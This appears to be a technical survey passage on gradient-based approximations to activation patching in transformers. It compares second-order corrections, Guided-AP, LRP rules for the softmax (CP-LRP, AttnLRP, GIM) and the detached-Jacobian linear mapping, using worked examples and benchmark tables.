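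The criticism is correct for head outputs, values and residual-stream states, and for the part of a query's effect that depends on later layers. In the earlier chain of two saturated heads, the true effect is −0.208. Recomputing the first softmax gives −0.020, and one second-order step on the original score gives −0.004. Recomputing the first softmax and then adding the quadratic term for the rest of the network gives −0.060. With five steps after the first softmax, the estimate is −0.198. An experimenter can use both corrections because they address different parts of the error.

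### Learning corrections from a few exact patches

Second derivatives are one way to predict the error. Zhang and colleagues' Guided-AP method instead measures the error on a few components and applies the result to the others. This works because many errors on a single prompt share the same sign.

In the main experiments, Guided-AP patches 256 neurons per layer. It first sorts the neurons by estimated effect into eight equal groups and draws eight neurons from each, for a sample of 64. The other 192 patches go to the neurons with the largest estimates, and their exact effects replace those estimates. Guided-AP corrects the estimates for all unpatched neurons by the same amount, the median error of the 64-neuron sample.

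This reduced the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, compared with patching only the top neurons for the same amount of time. The shift has to be calculated from a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the 256 top-ranked neurons instead, the error on the indirect object task was nearly twice the error with no shift.

They also timed second-order corrections for 256 neurons per layer. The table shows the results for the indirect object task, with the error as a share of the total true effect.

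| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching the top neurons | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One second-order step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Four second-order steps | 1.314% | 131.52 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

Running four second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336. These neurons were measured after their activation function, where little local curvature remains, but the slowness would be a problem for any component.

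A second version of Guided-AP measures the mean error of each attention head's estimates on earlier prompts and adds it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. On fact completion, 1,600 calibration patches reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two models, but on the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the error rose by 52%. The calibration patches went to the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, so a head's measured errors could come mostly from prompts on which its estimate was unusually high.

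This way of choosing patches also limits what Guided-AP can do about saturation. A saturated query has a tiny estimate, so it would rarely be among the components patched for having large estimates. A random sample of 64 would probably miss it too, and even if it were included, a single large error would barely change the median.

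## Replacing the softmax rule in the backward pass

Second derivatives, path averages and trial patches all add computation to a gradient estimate. Another option keeps the single backward pass but changes the rule it applies at the softmax. The forward pass and the model's output stay the same. But the resulting values are no longer derivatives of the output, so an analyst has to judge them by how well they predict the effects of real interventions.

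### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Several of these rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts with the model's output value, calls it relevance, and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Ideally each layer passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, a property called conservation. In a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its part of the sum:

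$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. Code usually adds a tiny constant to $z_j$ to avoid dividing by zero.

If $R_j$ equals $z_j$ times the gradient at $z_j$, then $z_j$ cancels and $R_i$ is $x_i$ times the gradient at $x_i$. In linear layers, LRP is therefore the same as gradient times input. The two can differ only at the nonlinear parts, which in a transformer are the softmax, the normalizations, the activation functions and the products of two computed quantities. An analyst can implement an LRP rule for one of these parts by changing its derivative in the backward pass. Multiplying the altered gradient by a change in activation, instead of by the activation itself, estimates a patching effect.

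### Treating the attention weights as constants

Gradient times input violates conservation in an attention head, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed. The values receive $\sum_j s_j g_j$ in total, which is exactly the relevance of the head's output. But the query receives relevance as well:

$$q \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} = \sum_j a_j s_j (g_j - \bar g) = \mathrm{Cov}_s(a, g).$$

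The keys together receive the same amount again, so the total is

$$\sum_j s_j g_j + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_s(a, g).$$

The second term appears whenever the attention scores and the weight gradients vary together, which is likely because both depend on the same tokens.

Ali and colleagues remove this term by detaching the attention weights. In the backward pass, the head is then a weighted sum with fixed weights, so only the values receive relevance. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. It requires one extra call in each attention layer's code and makes the backward pass slightly faster.

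The method also treats the standard deviation that a normalization layer divides by as a constant in the backward pass. Scaling the layer's whole input hardly changes its output, so with the ordinary gradient, gradient times input sums to almost zero. Detaching the standard deviation makes the layer linear in the backward pass, so it passes its relevance on to its input.

Treating the attention weights as constant removes the query-key route from the backward pass, so errors in that route cannot distort the attributions that arrive through the values. The rule does not correct for saturation, so in the standard example it gives the first score an attribution of exactly zero for any patch, while the true effect is −0.662.

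Ali and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. Starting from an empty input, they added back the parts of the original in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Averaged over the datasets, this area was 0.728 for gradient times input. Most of the improvement came from the normalization change, which alone raised the area to 0.777. Constant attention weights alone raised it to 0.737, and both changes together raised it to 0.783.

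### A Taylor rule for the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, continue the propagation through the softmax. They replace each attention weight by its first-order Taylor expansion around the actual scores,

$$s_k = \sum_j J_{kj}\, a_j + b_k,$$

where $J$ is the softmax Jacobian and the bias $b_k$ is whatever the linear part leaves over. Applying the linear rule gives score $a_j$ the fraction $J_{kj} a_j / s_k$ of the relevance of weight $s_k$. Since $J_{jj}/s_j = 1 - s_j$ and $J_{kj}/s_k = -s_j$ for $k \neq j$, adding up the shares from all weights gives

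$$R_{a_j} = a_j \Big( R_{s_j} - s_j \sum_k R_{s_k} \Big).$$

If the relevance of each weight is $s_k g_k$, the weight times its gradient, this becomes

$$R_{a_j} = a_j\, s_j (g_j - \bar g),$$

the attention score times the score gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule directly from the chain rule. It adds that an analyst can implement AttnLRP as gradient times input by modifying only the products, normalizations and activation functions. The softmax keeps its ordinary derivative, and with it the problem of saturation. In the standard example, the first score receives $6 \times 0.0049 = 0.029$, the same size as the linear estimate for lowering that score to 0.

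The three weights start with a relevance of 0.995 and pass 0.029 to the scores. The bias absorbs the rest, about 97%. Achtibat and colleagues justify the bias by noting that a softmax of all-zero scores still outputs $1/N$ for each of $N$ positions, so part of its output does not come from its inputs. But they reject the same kind of expansion for normalization layers because the bias there would absorb about 99% of the relevance, which is close to what it absorbs in a saturated softmax.

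Multiplying by the score causes a separate problem. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves the attention weights, the score gradients and the model's output unchanged, but it changes the attributions.

| Scores | First position | Second position | Third position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | 0.0295 | 0 | 0 | 0.0295 |
| (16, 10, 10) | 0.0785 | −0.0245 | −0.0245 | 0.0295 |
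| (0, −6, −6) | 0 | 0.0147 | 0.0147 | 0.0295 |

Adding the same constant to every score changes the individual attributions but not their sum, because the score gradients add up to zero. In the last row, the position with 99.5% of the attention has an attribution of zero. Such a shift can easily occur, for example through a bias vector in the key transformation. Two models that differ only in this bias compute identical outputs, but their scores receive different attributions.

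This affects attributions read at the scores or keys, but a key bias has no effect on attributions read further back. When LRP splits a score's relevance between the query and the key, it divides by the score, which cancels the factor $a_j$. The linear rule then assigns the key bias's share of the relevance to the bias itself. A patching estimate multiplies the score gradient by the change in the score, so it also avoids the problem if the constant is the same on both prompts.

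Achtibat et al. divide the relevance of each product in attention equally between its two factors, so the attention weights and the values get half each, and the query and key later get half each of the score's relevance. You et al. show that such a rule depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, computing $2 \times 3$ first assigns relevances of 6, 6 and 12 to the three factors, while computing $3 \times 4$ first assigns 12, 6 and 6, even though setting any one factor to zero lowers the product by 24. They also trained a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, where $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are the same function. The attributions under the two groupings had a correlation of only 0.79. In an ordinary head, the softmax lies between the two products, so this regrouping is impossible.

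Achtibat and colleagues found that AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP. They removed tokens from most to least relevant and in the opposite order, then measured the area between the two output curves. For Llama 2 7B, the area was 2.50 with AttnLRP and 1.72 with CP-LRP on film reviews, and 10.93 and 7.85 on Wikipedia text. The largest difference was in Mixtral 8x7b, where the top-ranked token belonged to the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. They attribute this difference to Mixtral's expert layers, which contain a softmax and products outside attention. The Mixtral result is therefore weak evidence about which rule suits the softmax inside an attention head.

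### A flatter softmax in the backward pass

The third rule changes the softmax derivative itself. GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), the method of Edin and colleagues, uses the ordinary softmax in the forward pass. For the backward pass, it divides the scores by a temperature $T$ and recomputes the weights as $\tilde s = \mathrm{softmax}(a/T)$. The score gradient becomes

$$\kappa\, \tilde s_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k \tilde s_k g_k \Big).$$

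The exact derivative of $\mathrm{softmax}(a/T)$ has $\kappa = 1/T$, while code that inserts $\tilde s$ into the usual formula has $\kappa = 1$. The published algorithm computes the gradients "using" the recomputed weights but does not specify whether to keep the factor $1/T$. Users can test the released package by passing the gradient (1, 0, 0) back through its softmax at scores (6, 0, 0). With $T = 2$, the first entry of the result is 0.041 if the code keeps the factor and 0.082 if it drops it. Keeping the factor at this temperature halves the gradient that arrives through queries and keys relative to the gradient that arrives through values.

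At $T = 2$, the weights in the standard example change from (0.995, 0.002, 0.002) to (0.909, 0.045, 0.045), which makes the derivative much larger. The next table applies the rule to several patches. With constant attention weights, every estimate would be zero.

| Scores before and after | $g$ | Ordinary gradient | $T=2$, factor kept | $T=2$, factor dropped | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
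| (6, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | −0.029 | −0.247 | −0.494 | −0.662 |
| (6, 0, 0) → (12, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | +0.029 | +0.247 | +0.494 | +0.005 |
| (0, 0, 0) → (6, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | +1.333 | +0.667 | +1.333 | +0.662 |
| (6, 6, 0) → (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −0.007 | −0.071 | −0.142 | −0.332 |
| (6, 6, 0) → (0, 6, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −0.004 | −0.036 | −0.071 | −0.001 |

The flatter softmax recovers a large part of the effect in the first row. Because the rule depends only on the clean scores, it also raises the estimate for a patch that pushes the head further into saturation and has almost no effect.

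With the factor dropped, $T = 2$ gives the gradient at the midpoint of a path like those used in the path methods. The path runs from the clean scores to a set of equal scores, where the head attends equally to all positions, and the scores $a/2$ lie halfway along it. This works best when the patch makes the scores roughly equal.

A fixed temperature has a stronger effect in a long context. Suppose one of 1,000 positions has a weight of 0.995 and the others have equal scores, so the top score is 12.2 above the rest. At $T = 2$, the top weight falls to 0.31. If a patch removes the score gap, the actual weight falls by 0.994. The ordinary gradient estimates a fall of 0.06, while the flatter softmax gives an estimate of 1.30 with the factor $1/T$ and 2.60 without it.

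Flattening can also reverse a gradient's sign, because it changes the weighted mean that each position is compared with. Take weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with weight gradients of 2, 0.8 and −5. The ordinary score gradient of the second position is −0.042, so a small increase in its score lowers the output. At $T = 2$, the third position gets more weight, the mean drops from 0.94 to 0.25, and the second position's gradient becomes +0.185 (or +0.092 with the factor $1/T$).

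### GIM's rules for normalization and products

GIM combines the flatter softmax with two changes from earlier LRP methods. The first is to treat the normalization factor as constant. Edin and colleagues justify this as a correction for another form of self-repair. Removing one component shrinks the residual stream, so the normalization amplifies the others and hides part of the removal's effect.

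The second change halves the gradient at each product of two computed quantities. The paper's example is a query and a key that both depend on the same number $X = 3$. With $W_Q = 4$ and $W_K = 5$, the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, so gradient times input gives 360, twice the true change. This happens because each term in the gradient holds one factor fixed and, when multiplied by $X$, already gives the full 180. The factor of 2 in front of the covariance in a head's total relevance arises for the same reason.

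Halving is correct in this example because $X$ goes to zero and affects both factors. If a patch instead changes $X$ from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, from 180 to 80. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 120, which is closer than the halved gradient's prediction of 60. If $X$ affects only the query, as when an S-Inhibition head changes a name mover's query but not its keys, setting $X$ to zero lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts this exactly, while the halved gradient predicts a fall of 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse when a component contributes more to one factor than to the other, but found that it still improved their results.

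The halvings also accumulate. A query's gradient passes through two products, weights with values and query with key, so GIM divides it by four. For a query patch in the standard example, with the output written as a weighted sum of the values 1, 0 and 0, the full method estimates −0.06 or −0.12, depending on the factor $1/T$. This is better than −0.029 but still at least five times too small. This underestimation may be one reason Zhang and Wang found mostly larger errors per head with GIM than with plain attribution patching. GIM's scores are better suited to ranking components than to estimating the size of an effect.

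### How much the softmax rule contributes

Edin and colleagues tested the flatter softmax on the self-repair cases described earlier. In Llama-3.2 1B, it predicted the effect of jointly removing the two largest scores more accurately than the ordinary gradient did, and results in other models were similar. This is a favourable test, because they had chosen cases that showed self-repair and had developed the rule by looking for techniques that matched joint removal.

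Their ablation study measured how much each part of GIM contributes when the method attributes an output to input tokens, across five models and six datasets. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in output as the highest-ranked tokens are replaced one after another, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the same measure starting from the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The table averages the published scores over all thirty model-dataset combinations.

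| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| GIM without the flatter softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| GIM without the constant normalization | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| GIM without the halved products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax change contributes by far the least. Adding it alone to the ordinary gradient slightly lowered the average comprehensiveness, from 0.38 to 0.37, while adding only the halved products raised it to 0.49. In some cases, the temperature also made little difference. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, the comprehensiveness for Llama-3.2 3B was 0.76 at $T = 1$, 0.75 at $T = 2$ and 0.75 at $T = 100$, where the backward softmax is almost uniform. But for Qwen-2.5 1.5B on the same dataset, sufficiency worsened from 0.25 to 0.31 and then 0.47 at the same three temperatures. Edin and colleagues report that each pair of model and dataset has its own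 best temperature. They chose $T = 2$ using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets.

Tokens influence the output largely through values and MLP layers, so token attribution may not show a benefit that the flatter softmax has for queries and keys. Edin and colleagues expect improvements in token attribution to carry over to circuits, but they did not repeat the ablation on circuits. GIM's strong circuit benchmark results are for all its modifications combined, so they don't isolate the effect of the softmax change.

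*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence about the parts outside the softmax. It keeps the formula of attribution patching (AtP) but replaces the gradient with one computed using LRP rules. These rules hold normalization factors constant and treat an activation function as multiplication by a fixed number. In the models with gated MLP layers, Qwen2 and Gemma2, they also halve the gradient at the gates. The paper lists the rule of constant attention weights as an option but does not use it in its experiments, so the softmax kept its ordinary derivative.

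They compared AtP and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts in which the two names swap roles. The table gives each method's correlations with the true patching effects, AtP first.

| Model | MLP outputs (AtP, RelP) | Residual stream (AtP, RelP) | Attention outputs (AtP, RelP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 |
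| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51, 0.97 | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50, 0.95 | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |

RelP does better everywhere except at the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. The improvement is largest at the MLP outputs and is small at the attention outputs in every model except GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, even the RelP correlations are only between 0.55 and 0.62. The experiment did not patch queries or keys, where the softmax derivative matters most.

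The results of Ali and colleagues, the GIM ablation and RelP all support changing the normalizations or the products first if an analyst can change only one thing in the backward pass. The softmax rule made less difference wherever researchers tested the parts separately.

### Comparison with leave-one-out on BERT

The two LRP methods differ in whether they pass relevance through the softmax. You et al. compared them on two BERT models trained to classify film reviews. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these leave-one-out effects with each method's attributions. CP-LRP's attributions correlated better with these effects on short sentences, while the two methods nearly tied on full-length reviews.

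They then started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in only some of BERT's twelve layers.

| Layers with constant attention weights | Correlation, short sentences | Correlation, full reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| First six | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| First nine | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Last six | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Last two | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

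On short sentences, most of the improvement came from the middle and late layers. Layer 10 had the largest single-layer effect, raising the correlation to 0.32. On full reviews, the differences were small, and constant weights in the last two layers made the agreement worse. The evidence for constant weights is reasonably consistent for the middle layers but depends on the dataset for the last layers.

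You and colleagues blame the linearized softmax for much of AttnLRP's error. They note that several of the middle and late layers had fairly flat attention, so saturation is probably not the main cause. The comparison also changes two things at once, because CP-LRP both skips the softmax and gives the values all of the head's relevance, while AttnLRP gives them half. They did not test an AttnLRP variant that holds the weights constant but still gives the values half the relevance. That test would show which change matters.

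Edin and colleagues found a similar pattern with different models and measures. When they scored each layer separately, GIM, which does backpropagate through the softmax, had its clearest advantage in the early layers, while a path-averaging method was slightly better in the middle and late layers.

### Joint or individual effects

These comparisons partly depend on what an attribution should estimate. Leave-one-out removes a single token, so it measures an individual effect. If two words in a review express the same opinion, removing either may change little, and a method that gives both a high score will correlate poorly with leave-one-out. Tests that remove many tokens in sequence also measure joint effects. The ranking of the two LRP methods on these tests changed with the dataset. In the tests by You and colleagues, the gap between the two removal orders was 0.83 for AttnLRP and 0.79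 for CP-LRP on short sentences, but 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP on full reviews.

The argument for individual effects is that they are well defined. Activation patching of one node has a single correct answer, whatever other nodes exist. The joint effect of a score depends on which other scores change with it, so it is undefined unless the attribution specifies them. In the last row of the earlier table, where only one of two interchangeable keys changes, GIM's estimate is at least 29 times the true effect.

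Edin and colleagues reply that a correct estimate of an individual effect can still mislead, as in the firing squad example. Each of the two interchangeable keys has almost no effect alone, but a circuit that omits both loses the behaviour. Circuit discovery keeps or removes many components together, so joint effects suit it better than individual ones.

But they concede that their rule does not determine which case applies. They assume that a perturbation always changes all the interacting scores, which they call naive and expect to be false for some inputs, models and perturbations. They suggest that later work should estimate whether a given perturbation will change several interacting scores, and then choose between the joint and the individual effect.

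When a noise prompt fixes the new value of a query, it also fixes all of that query's new scores, so the query-key correction can compute the joint change in attention exactly, without a temperature. The flatter softmax is more useful when there is no noise prompt, or when the node lies many layers earlier and the analyst cannot tell which scores it will change. If GIM ranks two keys highly and an experimenter checks them by patching one at a time, both will look like false positives, so it is worth patching them together before discarding either.

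## Writing a whole model as a linear map with attention held fixed

An attention head with constant attention weights is a linear function of its values. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extends this idea to a whole language model by also treating normalization factors and activation gates as constants. This gives one matrix for each input token, and together these matrices, called the detached Jacobian, reproduce the model's output up to rounding error. Because the method never differentiates the softmax, saturation cannot shrink its attributions, but the attributions also cannot explain why a head attended where it did.

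### Freezing the gate of a single function

Some language models use the activation function Swish, $f(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, in which the logistic function $\sigma$ acts as a gate on $x$. For an input of 2, the gate is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. If the code detaches the gate, the derivative of $f$ is just the gate's value, and $0.881 \times 2$ gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative also includes the change in the gate,

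$$f'(x) = \sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)\big(1 - \sigma(x)\big),$$

which is 1.091 here. Multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182, about a quarter too much.

The detached slope is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point on the curve, so multiplying it by the input gives the function's value. The ordinary derivative is the slope of the tangent at that point, so it predicts how the value responds to small changes in the input. The next table shows both.

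| Input | Output | Detached slope times input | Ordinary slope times input | True change if the input rises by 0.1 | Detached estimate | Ordinary estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 2.182 | +0.109 | +0.088 | +0.109 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −0.238 | 0.182 | −0.009 | +0.012 | −0.009 |

At −2, the detached slope even has the wrong sign for a small change.

For some networks, the ordinary Jacobian also reproduces the output. Suppose that scaling the input by $c$ scales the output by $c^k$. Differentiating $f(cx) = c^k f(x)$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

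$$J(x)\,x = k\,f(x).$$

ReLU networks without bias terms have $k = 1$, so their Jacobian times the input equals the output. Golden took the idea from Mohan and colleagues, who used this property in 2019 to interpret image-denoising networks. A normalization layer has $k = 0$, so its Jacobian times its input is zero. A transformer combines both kinds of layer with softmax attention, and no single $k$ fits the whole model.

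### The procedure for a whole model

The method needs no training and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

1. In every normalization layer, detach the factor that the layer divides by.
2. In every MLP layer, detach the activation gate.
3. In every attention head, detach the softmax output, so that gradients reach the head's input only through the values.
4. Run the model on a prompt with token embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and differentiate the output embedding $y$, the final vector that the model converts into logits, with respect to each $x_i$. This gives the matrices $J_i^+$.
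5. Multiply each matrix by its embedding and add up the results:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

The last step also checks the code, because the sum should match the model's own output.

The first of the method's two conditions is that the model's linear layers have no bias terms. Multiplying the derivative of $Wx + b$ by $x$ gives only $Wx$, so the sum would miss $b$ and everything that later layers compute from it. An analyst could restore exactness by treating each bias as an extra input, but then part of the output would not be attributed to any token.

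The second condition for exact reconstruction is that each nonlinear operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, so that freezing $A(x)$ leaves a map that is linear in $x$. Swish, GELU and the normalization layers all have this form. The condition is weak, because any function of one number can be written as $\frac{f(x)}{x}\,x$ wherever $x$ is not zero.

### The same algebra as constant-weight LRP

The rule of Ali and colleagues for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also detaches the attention weights and the normalization factors. Golden's method adds the activation gates and keeps whole matrices instead of a single score per token. If $w$ is the vector that turns the output embedding into one token's logit, then the contribution of input token $i$ to that logit is

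$$R_i = w^\top J_i^+ x_i.$$

This is gradient times input with the altered backward pass, and the contributions add up to the logit. Exact reconstruction is LRP's conservation property applied to every output coordinate at once.

One backward pass is enough to compute all the $R_i$ for a single logit, but the full detached Jacobian requires the gradient of every output coordinate. Embeddings in Meta's open model Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 coordinates, so the Jacobian for each input token is a matrix with 9.4 million entries.

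### Reconstruction in open models

Golden tested the method on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest of which was Qwen 3 14B, and demonstrated it on several others, including Phi 4 and OLMo 2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the norm of the reconstruction error was less than $10^{-13}$ of the norm of the output. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was not close to the output.

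The small error in this comparison shows that the code detached the right terms and overlooked no bias. Golden presents the comparison as validation of the method, but the algebra guarantees a small error whenever the two conditions hold, whatever the model has learned. The result is therefore not evidence that the matrices correctly describe what causes the output.

For an eight-token prompt, computing all the matrices took about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B. For longer prompts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the most important directions of a matrix without building it, but doesn't allow exact reconstruction. In Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 directions for prompts of up to 100 tokens, or only the top direction for each token for prompts of more than 400 tokens.

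### Reading the matrices

To interpret a matrix, Golden uses its singular value decomposition,

$$J_i^+ = \sum_k S_k\, \ell_k\, \rho_k^\top.$$

The matrix maps each right vector $\rho_k$, a direction in the input embedding, to the left vector $\ell_k$, a direction in the output, scaled by the singular value $S_k$. Golden then looks up the tokens whose embeddings are closest to each direction.

For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading right vectors decode to variants of words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and some tokens with no clear relation to it. The left vectors decode to possible continuations, including "most" and "first".

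The method also works for the output of any layer, or of its attention or MLP part. On the same prompt, Qwen 3 14B predicts "only". The directions in its early layers decode to unintelligible tokens. By layer 25, words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appear, and "only" joins the top tokens a few layers later. Some directions in these layers are much harder to connect to the prompt, such as one at layer 29 that decodes to a list including "Saddam", "Elvis" and "metaphor". The lists suggest how a prediction might develop, but not whether removing a direction would change it.

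Golden measures the effective number of directions in a matrix by its stable rank,

$$\frac{\sum_k S_k^2}{S_{\max}^2},$$

which is 1 if a single direction does everything. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to a layer's output fell steadily with depth. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the entire forward computation.

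This does not follow from the singular values alone, because the contribution of direction $k$ to the output, $S_k\,(\rho_k \cdot x_i)\,\ell_k$, also depends on how much of the embedding lies along $\rho_k$. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, the same as Qwen's average, but it maps the input $(0.05, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, so the weaker direction contributes twice as much as the stronger one. It is better to rank directions by $S_k\,|\rho_k \cdot x_i|$, or to check how well the top few reconstruct the output.

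### Steering with a matrix

Golden also used the matrices to change what a model writes. The experiment computes the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model completes with "Bridge", and applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt. It then blends the result with that prompt's normal activation at the layer:

$$f_{\text{steered}} = \lambda\, f(x_{\text{new}}) + (1 - \lambda)\, J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}}.$$

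Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B normally continued with "same scene as in the previous question". With steering, its continuation described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B continued a sentence about visiting New York with a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

The steering experiment applies a matrix computed from one prompt to the embeddings of another, where the matrix is no longer exact. This weakens Golden's claim, made in an online comment, that steering succeeds because the matrices are exact. A simpler possible explanation is that a matrix with a stable rank close to 1 sends most inputs in nearly the same output direction, so multiplying by it is much like adding an ordinary steering vector whose strength depends on the prompt. The published pilot has three examples. A comparison with a plain steering vector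 would show whether the matrix adds anything.

### Many matrices give the same output

A single input and output do not determine a matrix. If $N$ is any matrix with $Nx = 0$, then $J + N$ gives the same output as $J$. In the diagonal example above, the input $(0.05, 1)$ gives $(0.5, 1)$. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives exactly the same result, but its leading right vector is at a right angle to that of the first matrix. So the singular vectors that an analyst decodes depend on the choice of matrix as well as on the model's output.

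With several tokens, their individual contributions are not unique either. For any vector $b$, adding $b\,x_1^\top/\lVert x_1\rVert^2$ to the first token's matrix and subtracting $b\,x_2^\top/\lVert x_2\rVert^2$ from the second's raises the first token's contribution by $b$ and lowers the second's by $b$, without changing their sum.

Reasonable choices in the code also produce such alternatives. The MLP layers of Llama 3 multiply two quantities, each of which has a linear factor. Suppose the first quantity is 3 and comes from token A, and the second is 4 and comes from token B. Freezing the first quantity attributes the whole product, 12, to token B, and freezing the second attributes it all to token A. Some LRP methods halve the gradient, which gives each token 6. All three choices reconstruct the output exactly, as does any weighted average of them.

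Attention offers a similar choice. In the standard example, the output is the first attention weight, 0.995, which is the same as a head with values 1, 0 and 0. The detached Jacobian freezes the weight and gives the value at position one an attribution of 0.995, leaving nothing for the query or the keys. But the weight can also be written as

$$s_1 = \frac{s_1}{a_1}\, a_1 = 0.166 \times 6.$$

If we freeze the query, the value and the ratio $s_1/a_1$, the output is linear in the first key. This second map also reproduces 0.995 exactly, but it assigns all of the attribution to the key and none to the value.

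The table compares the changes these two maps predict with what the head actually does.

| Change at position one | True change in output | Detached Jacobian | Map through the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from 1 to 0 | −0.995 | −0.995 | 0 |
| Score from 6 to 5 | −0.008 | 0 | −0.166 |
| Score from 6 to 0 | −0.662 | 0 | −0.995 |
| Score from 6 to 0 and value from 1 to 0.5 | −0.828 | −0.498 | −0.995 |

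The detached Jacobian is the better choice because it correctly predicts what happens when the values change and the attention weights do not. Exact reconstruction alone could not have established this fact about how heads work. The last row is closest to what happens when an experimenter replaces a token, since a new token usually changes both the key and the value.

### What freezing attention leaves out

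By the product rule, the true derivative of attention has two terms, which *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) writes out for a full layer. For one head, a small change in the input changes the output by

$$\delta r = \sum_j s_j\, \delta v_j + \sum_j \delta s_j\, v_j.$$

The first term holds the weights fixed and the second contains the softmax Jacobian. Detaching the weights removes the second term.

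In a saturated head, the gradient through the softmax is already close to zero, so detaching the attention weights barely changes the estimate and does not correct it. Detaching matters much more in a head that still responds to its scores. With three equal scores, the ordinary gradient with respect to the first score is 0.222, while the detached gradient is still zero.

Earlier components therefore get no credit for their effects through a later head's queries or keys. To explain the attention, an analyst has to analyze the scores, for example by tracing each one to the query and key features that produced it.

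Golden acknowledges that the map is accurate only at the prompt for which it was computed, and that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different even a short distance away. Golden considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, never points in between. But activation patching also compares real prompts, which are usually much further apart than a small step, so a map that changes this quickly can't be relied on to predict how the model's output differs between them.

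Requiring one linear map to work for many inputs is a more demanding test of linearity. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fitted one linear map to each transformer block over a set of calibration data. In GPT-2, the maps explained about 95% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. In Mistral 7B, they explained 17% for the first block, 58% for block 15 and 93% for the last. Replacing only the last block with its linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, but replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, because errors accumulated and each replacement changed the inputs of later blocks. These maps are far less accurate than Golden's at any one prompt, but their accuracy is better evidence of whether a block is close to linear, because it depends on how the model behaves across inputs.

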